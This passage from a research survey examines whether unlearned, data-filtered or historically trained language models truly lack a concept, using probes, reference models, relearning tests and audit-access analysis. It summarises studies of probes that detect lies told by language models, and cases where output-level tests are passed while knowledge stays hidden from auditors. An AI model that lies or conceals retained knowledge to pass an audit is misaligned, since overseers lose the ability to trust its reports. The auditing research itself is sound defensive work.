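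The decoder is also much larger than Dingeto's direction, which has one weight for each number in an activation, or 4,096 for Zephyr. A decoder for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 131 million weights. It starts from weights that already turn activations into English, and is then trained on most of the answers the model was meant to forget. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, warn that some tests meant to measure what knowledge is left in a model teach it the missing material again. They recommend that a test introduce as little new information as possible.

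Testing on unseen questions only partly solves this problem. The biographies include 400 questions about 20 authors, so a random split leaves about 16 questions about each author in the decoder's training set. A decoder that has learned an author's country and genre may guess other details correctly. On the biology questions, the decoder can combine the training answers with ordinary science that the model was never supposed to forget. The language model that graded these answers also gave partial credit.

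Training the same kind of decoder on a model that had never seen the material would show how much of the recovery comes from such guessing. Reisizadeh and colleagues compared the unlearned models with the original one and with their own outputs, but did not run this control. It would have been easy for the biographies, because the authors are invented and the language model had not been trained on them before the researchers' own training. The amount recovered from a model that never saw the material can be large. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, a 2026 study of image classifiers, a linear probe recognised 45 per cent of aeroplane pictures even in a classifier trained without any.

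The evidence that something survives unlearning is better when researchers do have such a comparison. The fast relearning that Kaleem observed after both NPO and RMU is one example. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) took a small model that had memorised nine secrets and trained it to imitate a model that had never memorised them. Its probability of reciting a secret fell to about 3 in 100,000. Yet a probe for memorised text still scored 0.922 on a secret left out of the probe's training, compared with at most 0.661 at any layer of the imitated model.

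Rupa and Andy also found that a probe can suggest forgetting where there is none. After one kind of unlearning, a newly trained probe put every held-out text in the wrong class. Its accuracy of zero looks like complete erasure, but reversing its answers would have made them all correct. Such a reversal doesn't explain Dingeto's results after RMU, because a reversed probe would have scored far below the 0.25 expected from guessing.

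Dingeto's results therefore show that unlearning can make answers unreadable along a direction that works reliably on a model that only withholds them. The decoder results show that this isn't enough to conclude that the knowledge is absent, but without a comparison to a model that was never taught it, they don't establish how much remains.

### How a small network hides a feature

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied suppression in a network small enough to trace completely. The network, which is of the same type as those of Elhage and colleagues, compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them, replacing negative outputs with zero. In the main experiments, two of the features, A and B, lie in opposite directions along the same axis. The researchers trained the network to stop reporting B while still reporting the other 15 features.

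When only B is present, with strength m, its output before the negative values are removed is

z = qm + b

where q is how strongly the network responds to B and b is a constant called the bias. Suppose that q is 1 and that training lowers b from −0.1 to −1.2. An input with B at strength 0.5 used to give an output of 0.4 and now gives zero, the same as an input without B. But z is still higher with B (−0.7) than without it (−1.2). The network still distinguishes the two inputs, and only the last step hides the difference.

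This happened in all 100 networks of this kind. After the suppression, their outputs detected B with a score of 0.505, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring the one bias to its earlier value raised the score to 0.815. The recovery was incomplete. At a false alarm rate of about 1 per cent, the restored networks detected only 35.5 per cent of inputs containing B.

Samanta and colleagues also tried flipping negative values of z to positive. This also increased B's output, but the output was largest when B was absent, and detection fell to 0.159. A tester who sees a suppressed output return should therefore check that it returns only for the right inputs.

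In those experiments, the researchers had frozen the weights that compress the features, so training could not alter the representation of B. When they let these weights change, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer helped. A linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, fell only from 0.931 to 0.722, but a little random noise in the activations reduced it to chance as well.

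The penalty on B's output was not needed for this loss. Training only the other 15 outputs shrank B's direction just as much, but not when the researchers removed B from the inputs. B occurs independently of the other features, so its contribution to the shared numbers is only a disturbance to their outputs, and training reduces it. In a simplified version of the network, the added error is

(σ²/n) vᵀHv

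where v is B's direction, σ² the variance of B, n the number of features, and H a matrix describing how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Shrinking v reduces the error unless the other outputs don't respond to v at all. A feature may therefore fade because it gets in the way of others, even if nobody trains the network to remove it.

The gap between the linear and tree probes resembles the disagreement over Zephyr, except that B is part of the network's input. Even a network with random weights would carry B into its four numbers, so the tree probe's success doesn't show that anything learned has survived. In the earlier terms, B is closer to a category than to a stored fact. Samanta and colleagues say their results don't establish that language models unlearn in this way. Restoring the bias also requires a copy of the network from before the suppression, which an outside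 tester may not have.

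## Comparisons with models that never learned the concept

The most direct way to test whether a model lacks a concept is to compare it with a model that was never trained on the concept, using the same probe on both. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not have this comparison. Unlike an untrained network, the comparison model has learned the grammar, topics and other features that might help the probe.

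There are four ways to get a reference model that never learned the concept. Developers can retrain a model from scratch on the same text without the concept, which gives the closest match but usually costs too much for a large model. Researchers can invent facts, which no existing model can have learned, and teach them to one copy of a model but not to another. This is cheap, but it works only for stored facts, not for a category such as toxicity. They can also filter a real subject out of the training text, or train only on text written before the subject existed. Both can produce a model that lacks a whole subject, though some of the material tends to get through.

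### Models built to be in a known state

Kaleem used invented facts to find out which tests of absence can be trusted. Each of 156 made-up people was assigned a birth city from a list of 12, such as Paris or Cairo. The models were meant to forget 48 of these people and remember 60, and the remaining 48 were controls that no model was taught. The base models were GPT-2 Small (12 layers) and Qwen3-0.6B (28 layers).

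Kaleem built three kinds of "anchor" from each base model. An anchor is a model whose state is known from how it was made. Kaleem trained the *present* anchor on the first two groups until it answered almost every question about them correctly. The three *absent* anchors, trained with different random seeds, went through their data the same number of times, but that data had no record of the 48 people to be forgotten. The *suppressed* anchors began as copies of the present one. Kaleem then trained them with NPO, which lowers the probability of unwanted answers, and let only their upper layers change. These were the last layer in one GPT-2 version and the last three in another. The frozen layers compute the same activations as before, so anything they held about the 48 people is still there.

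A test can show that a model lacks a fact only if it can distinguish the suppressed anchors from the absent one. Kaleem then applied the tests that did to ordinary unlearned models. For a fair comparison, Kaleem took each model at the first point where it named the right city for at most 15 per cent of the forgotten people without losing too much accuracy on the others or on general text. Few models reached that point. RMU, which scrambles the activations for unwanted text, never did on GPT-2, and NPO mostly needed a looser limit on Qwen3. The results therefore cover five NPO models and one RMU model.

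The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen forgotten person scores higher in the tested model than in the absent anchor. A value of 0.5 means the test finds no difference, and a value near 0 means the tested model almost always scores lower. The "logit lens" applies the model's output step to activations from the middle layers to see how likely the right city would be if the model stopped there. The relearning test retrains a model on half of the forgotten people and measures how much its accuracy rises for the other half, compared with the effect of retraining on people it was never taught.

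| Test | Suppressed anchors | NPO | RMU (Qwen3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81 to 0.89 | 0.52 to 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88 to 1.00 | 0.32 to 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Log-probability of the right city | 0.10 to 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.17 |

All four tests separated the suppressed anchors from the absent one, but the models' answers did not. On GPT-2, the other two absent anchors scored between 0.44 and 0.56 on every test except relearning, which Kaleem ran on only one absent anchor, so differences between training runs can't explain the GPT-2 results on those three tests.

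Kaleem concludes that probes and relearning give opposite results for the unlearned models. The conflict is clear for RMU, at 0.50 against 0.82, but much weaker for NPO on Qwen3, where the last-layer probes scored 0.57 to 0.62 and relearning scored 0.58 to 0.61. With 48 people in each group, chance can move such a score by about 0.12 in either direction.

The contrast looks sharper on Kaleem's second scale, which places a model's average score between those of two anchors:

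position = (tested model − absent anchor) / (present anchor − absent anchor)

On this scale, the NPO models on Qwen3 score 0.01 to 0.11 for a probe three quarters of the way through the network and 0.70 to 0.84 for relearning. But the present anchor already has the answers and so has little to relearn, which probably makes the denominator small. RMU scores 3.2, which would mean it had learned the facts better than a model that never forgot them. Kaleem acknowledges that the scale is unstable when the two anchors are close together.

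Using models in a known state also exposed a bad test and a software error. The test, an earlier one, counted a change as specific to the forgotten people if their activations had moved at least 1.5 times as far as those of the controls. On GPT-2, it rejected an erasure with LEACE that left nothing a linear probe could read. On Qwen3, it accepted a suppressed anchor with 27 of its 28 layers unchanged. The software error made GPT-2 read some prompts at the wrong positions, so the present anchor seemed to have the facts about only 38 per cent of the people to be forgotten and 33 per cent of those to be kept. After the correction, it had the facts about all of them. Without a model known to have the facts, the error would have looked like partial forgetting.

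### Answers that are too unlikely

The last row of the table requires only the probability that a model gives to the right city. Kaleem reports it as a log-probability in nats, where a fall of 1 nat divides the probability by about 2.7. On GPT-2, the absent anchor averaged −9.0, a probability of about 1 in 8,000. The two NPO models averaged −33 and −36, and the suppressed anchors averaged −28 and −46. On Qwen3, the NPO models were 23 to 46 nats below the absent anchor, and the RMU model was 8 nats below it.

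Guessing evenly among 12 cities would score −2.5. The absent anchor probably scores lower because training on the other people made it name one city confidently, and that city is usually wrong for someone who wasn't in its training data.

NPO goes further because nothing in its loss stops it at the level of a model that never learned the fact. The push on an answer fades as the answer becomes less likely, but only slowly at Kaleem's setting of β = 0.1. By the earlier formula, an answer that starts out nearly certain and falls to a log-probability of −9 nats still receives 58 per cent of the push it would get from gradient ascent.

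The models may avoid naming any city for these people, which would explain how they can make the right city such an unlikely answer when a probe can't find it in their activations. This is a guess, because Kaleem gives figures only for the right city, but it seems likelier than the models lowering just the right city for each person. If they did that, their output would reveal which city was right, and that city would almost never come first among the 12. In these models it came first for up to 15 per cent of people, against 8 per cent expected by chance.

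In the NPO models on GPT-2, about two thirds of the fall also appeared for the controls, people no model had been taught about. The remaining 8 to 10 nats were specific to the forgotten people, so the models do treat them differently from the controls. A very low probability is therefore good evidence that someone trained the model against these questions, but weaker evidence that the model still holds the answers.

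### A gap in the opposite direction

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, researchers taught invented facts to nine small models from five families, then tried various ways of removing the facts. For each model, they also trained a reference on the same stream of text without those facts. Among the unlearned models that matched the reference well on wordings used in training, the loss on new wordings was 2.82 nats lower than for facts the models had never learned. A loss that much lower means the right answers were about 17 times more probable, so these models still had some of the knowledge. Kaleem cites this gap as an independent finding of the same effect, but it runs in the opposite direction, since Kaleem's unlearned models made the right answers too unlikely.

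The same paper also describes excessive suppression in a separate comparison, where gradient ascent and NPO raised the loss on forgotten facts far above the reference model's. That result would have supported Kaleem's result. Together, the two papers suggest checking for a mismatch in both directions and on wordings that the unlearning did not use.

How close a match should be depends on how much reference models differ from one another. The researchers retrained the reference three times for one model in each family and compared the loss on individual facts between runs. Nine out of ten shifts were below 0.93 nats in the typical family and below 2.92 nats in the noisiest. Thresholds chosen without a reference did badly. The researchers had first required, among other things, a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the facts a model was meant to keep, but the retrained references passed all the requirements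 in only 1 of 45 cases.

Matching outputs do not prove absence either. In another test, the researchers took models that knew the facts and subtracted 10 from the output score of each answer that was supposed to be forgotten. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed every test based on outputs alone, because the penalty happened to bring the answer close to the reference's level. Someone who knew that level could choose a penalty to match it.

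A reference model should also be trained on the same data, apart from the concept being tested. On the TOFU benchmark, a model trained on only 180 of the 200 invented authors had a loss of 0.5 to 2 nats on questions about the other 20, compared with about 8 nats on newly invented questions. It had never seen those 20 authors, but it had learned from the other 180 what such answers look like. A tester who used the new questions as the standard would have wrongly concluded that the model knew the missing authors.

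### Retrained image classifiers

*Erased, but Not Gone* makes this kind of comparison for a category, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers trained ten classifiers without any aeroplane pictures and compared them with classifiers that had learned aeroplanes and then undergone unlearning. They also trained a linear probe on the activations of each kind of classifier, using all ten labels. The table shows the share of aeroplane pictures recognised, with results for four of the seven unlearning methods they tested.

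| Classifier | By the classifier itself | By the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| Retrained without aeroplanes | 0% | 45.1% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% |
| Unlearned with SSD | 0% | 70.2% |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% |
| Unlearned with POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% |

Random guessing among ten classes would give 10 per cent. Against that baseline, even the retrained classifier would seem to have the concept, because features learned from birds, ships and other classes are enough to pick out many aeroplanes. If the baseline is instead the retrained classifier's 45 per cent, only SCRUB of the four methods appears to have removed the concept.

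Another measure did separate SCRUB from retraining. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two networks arrange the same pictures, and a score of 1 means the arrangements are the same apart from rotation and scale. On aeroplane pictures, pairs of retrained classifiers scored between about 0.78 and 0.84, and an extra retrained classifier scored within that range. SCRUB averaged 0.52 against the retrained classifiers. But a network can differ from retrained ones for reasons other than leftover knowledge. A method called UNSIR scored 0.02 after damaging the network so badly that accuracy on the other nine classes fell to 28 per cent.

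The relearning results are also mixed. Seven of the ten retrained classifiers learned to recognise 90 per cent of aeroplanes after 44 to 48 passes over five aeroplane pictures. SSD classifiers needed 25 to 35 passes. SCRUB classifiers needed only four or five, but by then they misclassified every picture from the other classes.

The 45 per cent figure is specific to this experiment. The classifiers started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, a related set that has rockets but no aeroplane class, rather than from random weights. The researchers also seem to have scored the probe on the pictures it was trained on.

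### Invented authors

*The Geometry of Ignorance* avoids retraining by comparing concepts within the same model. The researchers asked ten chat models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, 96 questions about the Harry Potter novels and 100 about TOFU's invented authors. No model answered any TOFU question correctly.

For each question, the researchers also wrote a version without the identifying names and subtracted its activation from the original's. The difference should reflect what the names add. They divided the questions on each subject into ten groups, averaged the differences within each group, and scaled each average to length 1. They then calculated the mean squared distance between these directions, which is 0 if they are all identical and 2 if they are at right angles. The Harry Potter directions were closer together in all ten models, by an average of 1.20 on this measure (95 per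 cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.24).

Familiarity may not be the only reason for the gap. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world with recurring characters. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so 100 questions cover at least five unrelated people. Their directions might differ even in a model that had learned about all of them. The researchers repeated the test with Star Wars, but that is also a single fictional world. They also chose the layer with the largest gap for each model, although they report that a fixed layer 80 per cent of the way through did about as well.

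Kaleem taught birth cities to one copy of a model and not to another. Doing the same with these authors would remove the difference between subjects. The researchers did train models to forget real subjects, but they compared the results with how easily attacks could recover the knowledge, not with a model that had never learned it.

### Models trained on filtered text

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without biology related to weapons have an unfiltered counterpart, which is rare for models of their size. The counterpart has the same design and number of parameters (6.9 billion) and was trained on the same number of tokens (550 billion). A tester can therefore compare two models that differ mainly in whether their training data covered this subject.

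A model can beat chance on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge without having the knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, when guessing among four options should give 25. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored at chance on that version.

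Some attacks raised the multiple-choice scores without necessarily recovering any facts. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to the activations that would make the models answer correctly, and these worked surprisingly well on multiple choice but not on the other version. They suspect the changes exploited general tricks for multiple-choice questions. Training the filtered models on deliberately false documents about the subject also often raised their scores. A tester who changes activations until an answer appears may therefore be teaching the model to pass the test.

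The filtered models lacked facts more than the concepts that make up those facts. They could answer questions about a scientific abstract placed in the prompt, which requires a working understanding of viruses, genes and infection. Filtering did not remove ordinary biology, so the models could combine concepts they had learned with details from the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' answers and the effects of further training, but did not train probes on activations. They list as an open question what ignorance looks like inside a model, and released the models partly so that others could study it.

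In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) probed filtered models for the missing subject, medicine. They removed medical content from a collection of educational web text and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered either whole documents or individual tokens that a classifier marked as medical. One version of token filtering replaced those tokens with a placeholder. Another left them in the input but did not train the model to predict them.

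The largest model trained with placeholders did so badly on medical text that an unfiltered model could match it with one seven-thousandth of the training computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They could still produce medical words when a question contained some, but almost always misused them, as when one called bone cysts "a type of bacteria".

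Linear probes separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models had learned to separate tokens they had trained on from tokens they had not. A probe can use that difference even if the model has learned nothing about medicine, so the probe's success alone does not show that the filter failed.

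A second set of probes supports this explanation. These probes performed poorly on the filtered models when distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Both subjects were missing from the training text, so unfamiliarity did little to help tell them apart. Rathi and Radford argue that toxicity is different, because a filtered model's training text still contains the words used in toxic text, just not in toxic contexts.

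Some real medical knowledge may also have survived, because the classifier disagreed with the researchers' own labels on about 11 per cent of tokens, and in the version without placeholders the models read medical words as context. Testing a network with random weights would help to show how much of the first result depended on training. But even the crude distinction was useful, which shows that a model can learn to distinguish a subject from others without learning its content. After training to refuse medical questions, the model with placeholders refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions.

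### Models trained on old text

A model trained only on old text should lack every later concept. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.2-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English written between 1700 and 1913. Most of the text came from scanned books in Harvard's library. They removed modern library stamps, donors' notes, web addresses and publishers' details. They also took the answers used in chat training from old texts, because answers written by a modern model would have introduced modern ideas.

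Such leaks are common. Luo and colleagues mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google", and another with a cutoff of 1930 that correctly named the American president of 1936. To check their own model, they measured the probability it assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Historical models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while the probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, changed little over time.

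Liu (2026) found in *Lüshi-1840*, working with classical Chinese, that surprise is an imprecise measure. The books had no publication dates, so Liu first dated each one by the earliest dynasty name in its opening lines. This placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting model was supposed to be trained only on text up to 1840, but it could name the reign that began in 1851.

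Liu then redated and cleaned the collection, leaving 12,262 books, and trained a new model with 983 million parameters. A search for signs of later writing that the cleaning rules did not check for still found at least four books apparently written after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

Relative to a modern model, the new model's surprise at events after 1840 was 1.38 times its surprise at events up to 1820, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.33 to 1.44. But the rise was gradual and began well before 1840, from 0.88 times the modern model's surprise for events of the 1770s to 1.04 times for the 1820s and 1.31 times for the 1850s. The court chronicles in the new model's training text stop at 1820, and when Liu trained smaller models with and without later court records, their results diverged from the 1820s onward. A different model showed a rise of 1.09 even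 though its training collection included the history used in the test. None of Liu's tests on the new model revealed the late material that the search had found in the books. Surprise can show which periods a model's training text covers extensively, but not whether that text includes a few later books.

### Building a missing concept from parts

A historical model can also generate a sensible description of something absent from its training data. Liu gave the new model a mid-nineteenth-century term for the train, literally "fire-wheel carriage", and its output attributed the name to "the force of fire". The model had inferred one true property of trains from the word itself. The earlier, contaminated model's output identified the term as what people now call a train. Liu chose this example for illustration, so it doesn't show how often such inferences succeed.

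In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model on texts from 1800 to 1875 and asked it about later inventions. It described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung", which draws on concepts from the period but has nothing to do with computers. A fluent explanation is therefore not evidence that a model has assembled the right concept.

Liu, like Luo and colleagues, describes tests of model outputs. Neither they nor Grigorian and Yaghoobian report training a probe on activations to look for a concept from after the cutoff. Rathi and Radford's medical probes are therefore the only direct evidence from these filtered or historical models about whether a missing subject can be decoded.

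Someone could probe TypewriterLM for nuclear reactors, which nobody had built or described in 1913. A probe that separated passages about reactors from ordinary passages might only be detecting unfamiliar words, as the medical probes may have done. Comparing reactors with another later invention, such as television, would make unfamiliarity less useful for telling the passages apart. But the probe could then rely on uranium, heat and steam, all of which appear in the model's training text. The comparison passages would need to mention these too, without describing a reactor. Even if a linear probe still succeeded, it might be combining familiar features that the model had never combined.

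## What an external auditor can conclude

Kaleem had the model's weights, comparison models in a known state and a complete record of the training text. An outside auditor usually gets only some of these, which limits what the audit can conclude.

### What each kind of access makes testable

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only send prompts and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as output probabilities and some activations, and lets the auditor train the model further on chosen data. White-box access covers all activations and gradients. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines the same names differently: white-box access includes checkpoints and training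 data, and grey-box access means the logs and prompts of a deployed system, without the model's weights. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor had access to instead of naming a level.

| What the auditor has | What it makes testable | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Whether particular prompts bring out the concept | Whether the concept is absent, suppressed or unused |
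| Activations | Whether a stated kind of probe decodes the concept | Whether the model learned it |
| Weights | Whether the model uses the concept on a stated task, and how fast it relearns it | Whether an unused concept is absent |
| Checkpoints | Whether later training changed the representation | What a model without exposure would score |
| Reference model and activations | Whether the model represents the concept more clearly than a model without exposure | Differences too small to detect, and forms the probe can't read |
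| Training records | Whether the training text contained the concept | What the model learned from it |

Anyone who downloads Beam can compute its activations, edit them and retrain the model. But the download doesn't include a comparable model that never saw sexual content, and an outsider can't count what the filters missed without the training text. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure about that text. At the lowest, the developer names the excluded topics. At the next, the developer also estimates how much unwanted material got past the filters, and at the highest it lets the auditor run controlled searches of the data. Only the upper two would help improve on the guess of 24 million tokens.

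Comparing checkpoints helps distinguish filtering from suppression. If a probe's score drops between the end of the main training run and release, later training changed how the model represents the concept, so filtering can't be the whole explanation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives other reasons to test earlier versions too, including risks that arise while a company uses a model internally before release.

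Time also limits what an auditor can conclude. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week. An auditor could run a set of probes in a week, but that is unlikely to be long enough for a developer to train several reference models.

### How far one resource replaces another

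An auditor who can't get more access may be able to get more data or computing power. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far these can make up for limited access. They simulated three kinds of audit, each with a small neural network as the probe. They varied the number of model layers the probe had access to, the number of queries to the model, and the size of the probe.

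In one audit, researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers and used a probe to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. With a fairly large probe, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, because the difference in treatment is a property of the outputs.

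Another audit tested whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50, which is chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Giving it the numerical score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06, and the first hidden layer another 0.05.

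The remaining audit used probes to look for lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probes received a question and the model's reply, but not the instruction to answer honestly or to deceive. With 3,000 labelled replies and no hidden layers, they averaged 0.90. With the hidden layer closest to the output, they averaged 0.92 with only 100 labelled replies and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added at most 0.01. For Mistral alone, more data could make up for the missing layers.

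More data can therefore replace access only if the data contain some information about the auditor's question. The yes-or-no predictions contained none, and the answers from Kaleem's models contained almost none about whether a fact was absent or suppressed. An auditor who has only outputs like these would learn little from a million more prompts.

The lie detectors also did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With all the data and layers, they scored 0.99 on the kind they were trained on but averaged 0.67 on others. Detectors for two of the models were close to chance on one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one. Training on more examples of the original kind usually made this slightly worse. An auditor who trains a probe on one type of text about a concept and tests it on another could see a similar failure and wrongly conclude that the model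 lacks the concept.

Goyal and colleagues did not include weights or training data among the resources they varied, and none of their audits tested whether a model lacked something. Their results are a guide to finding a property that is present, as an auditor tries to do in a positive control.

### When examples are scarce

Auditors can collect thousands of toxic posts, but they may have only a handful of examples of a dangerous technique. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on 1 to 10 examples of spam or of dishonest answers, together with 1,750 ordinary emails or 340 honest answers. Including this many ordinary examples raised the average score of the five best kinds of probe by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, compared with using equal numbers of both kinds of example. With 50 to 150 examples of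 spam or dishonesty, the advantage almost disappeared.

Doubling the number of spam examples with text written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real spam, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 with generated text made the probes worse, probably because they learned the style of that text. Larger models tended to need fewer examples.

These results show that a few examples can be enough to find a concept a model has, but they give little evidence of how often a probe with so few examples misses one. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only cases where the model already gave the right answer when asked, such as emails it correctly identified as spam. Spam is also an easy concept, and they probed only one layer of each model. By the earlier calculation, a weakly represented concept can be nearly undetectable even with 1,000 examples of each class.

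An auditor with five examples of the concept should train the positive control's probe on five examples too, and repeat this with many different sets of five. If the control probes succeed only half the time, a single failure on the concept is weak evidence that the model lacks it. If the auditor uses generated examples of the concept, the same generator should write the examples without it, so that the probe can't tell the two apart by style.

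### Inferring exposure from activations

If the developer won't disclose the training text, an auditor might try to tell from the activations whether the model has seen particular documents. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) tests this approach on benchmark questions, which can inflate a model's test scores if they appear in the training text. Braun trains a linear probe at each layer to distinguish questions the model may have seen from questions it has not. The probe should succeed if the model represents familiar text differently.

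The probe will also use any other difference between the two sets. Braun therefore requires a reference set that is indistinguishable from the suspect set by text alone. The best way to get one is to split a collection at random before training and withhold half of it. To check the match, Braun trains a classifier on features that don't depend on the model's processing of the text. This classifier scored 86 per cent on a widely used set of Wikipedia passages split by date, so a successful probe there would not be evidence of exposure. It scored 49 to 52 per cent when separating training text from held-out text in the Pile, a published training collection.

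The probe must also read the activations before the answer appears. Otherwise it may detect that the model answers a question well, which can result from exposure or from other causes.

Even small differences in wording may be easier to read at some layers than at others. Braun corrects for this with a *placebo* comparison between two groups of questions that the model has not seen, chosen to differ in wording about as much as the suspect and reference sets do. The test statistic is

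T = Σ_ℓ w_ℓ (A_ℓ − P_ℓ)

where A_ℓ is the accuracy of the real probe at layer ℓ, P_ℓ the accuracy of the placebo probe, and the weights w_ℓ add up to zero. Suppose the real probes score 52, 54 and 57 per cent at an early, a middle and a late layer, the placebo probes score 52, 53 and 55, and the weights are −1, 0 and 1. Then T is (57 − 55) − (52 − 52), or 2 points. An advantage that is equal at every layer cancels out. To find out how large T could be by chance, Braun shuffles the labels many times and retrains the probe each time. A further control runs the whole procedure on random labels, which should produce nothing.

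With these controls in place, the method found no exposure. All four tests on the Pile were negative. Braun then tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers had deliberately put benchmark questions into its training text, either 7 or 50 times each. One of four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075, but it was for the questions repeated 7 times, and we would expect a probe that detects familiarity to respond more strongly to those repeated 50 times. The result also depended on which questions happened to be in the placebo groups. When Braun accounted for that variation, the p-value rose to 0.0745.

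The method therefore failed to detect questions that the model had seen 50 times, so an auditor can't take a negative result as evidence that a model never saw a document. Braun recommends reporting a *detection floor* with every negative result, meaning the smallest number of copies that the test would detect 80 per cent of the time. Measuring this floor requires models trained on known numbers of copies. Merullo and colleagues' frequency estimates from a model's geometry were also too imprecise to show that a term was missing.

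### How much a negative result should change

A negative result is more informative if the test usually detects the concept in models that have it. Bayes' rule expresses this as

P(absent | negative) = P(negative | absent) P(absent) / P(negative)

where P(negative) is the overall chance of a negative result, whether the concept is absent or present. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the auditor starts with even odds, and the test is negative for 90 per cent of models that lack the concept and 30 per cent of models that have it. After a negative result, the probability of absence is

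(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

If the two rates are instead 55 and 45 per cent, the probability is 0.55, so the test has barely changed the auditor's view.

An auditor has only a weak test when probe scores overlap heavily. Suppose models with the concept score 1 point higher on average than models without it, and scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the threshold is halfway between the two averages, about 55 per cent of models with the concept and 45 per cent of models without it will score above it. The test's AUC, a measure of how well it separates the groups, is 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. This is similar to the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaleem got from the models' answers alone.

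The starting odds matter as much as the test. If an auditor thinks a model trained on trillions of words has only a 10 per cent chance of lacking a common concept, a negative result from the better test raises that chance to just 25 per cent. A second negative result from a probe at a neighbouring layer, trained on the same examples, adds much less than the first, because such probes tend to fail together. If the two results were independent, they would turn even odds into 9 to 1 that the concept is absent.

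An auditor can better estimate how often probes miss a concept the model has by testing them on a positive control, a concept the model is known to have, that is similarly difficult to detect. The estimated miss rate here is 30 per cent. An easier control would make the auditor overconfident that a concept is absent when the probes fail to find it.

### A worked audit

The audit below and its numbers are invented. A developer filtered the training text for its language model, which has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and says the model therefore "has no concept of sexual content". The auditor has the weights, and the developer agrees to train other models for comparison.

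The model has read medical and legal texts, so it must have learned something about sex. The developer therefore narrows the claim to explicit sexual writing, excluding medical, legal and romantic writing. The auditor will test whether the model has learned structure for that category. They would need training records to answer the separate question of whether the filters removed every example, and relearning tests to find out whether someone could easily teach the model the category.

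The developer trains four reference models of the same size on the same text, after a stricter filter has removed more sexual material and all graphic violence. Graphic violence is the positive control because the audited model was trained on plenty of it. The developer also trains one model with the sexual material left in, then trains a copy of that model to refuse sexual requests. The four reference models serve as Kaleem's absent anchors, the model with the sexual material left in as the present anchor, and its copy as the suppressed anchor.

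The auditor collects 10,000 test passages, half of them explicit, and matches the others to these for length, characters and setting. The non-explicit passages include the medical and romantic ones that a filter tends to let through. A classifier given only the words scores 72 per cent, so a probe has to beat that. Before seeing any results, the auditor sets a margin of 3 points and commits to probing every layer, at the last token and on an average over the passage. The table gives the results for the layer where the audited model outscores the reference models by the most.

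| Test | Audited model | Reference models (average) | Exposed model | Exposed model trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for explicit writing | 74.0% | 73.2% | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Probe for graphic violence | 86.0% | 74.1% | Not tested | Not tested |

The probe detects the concept in the model that refuses to express it, so suppression alone would not have hidden the concept from the probe. The audited model scores 0.8 points above the reference average. If the four reference models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the 90 per cent interval for the difference is about −0.5 to 2.1 points, which is within the margin. The auditor gets similar results with a more flexible probe.

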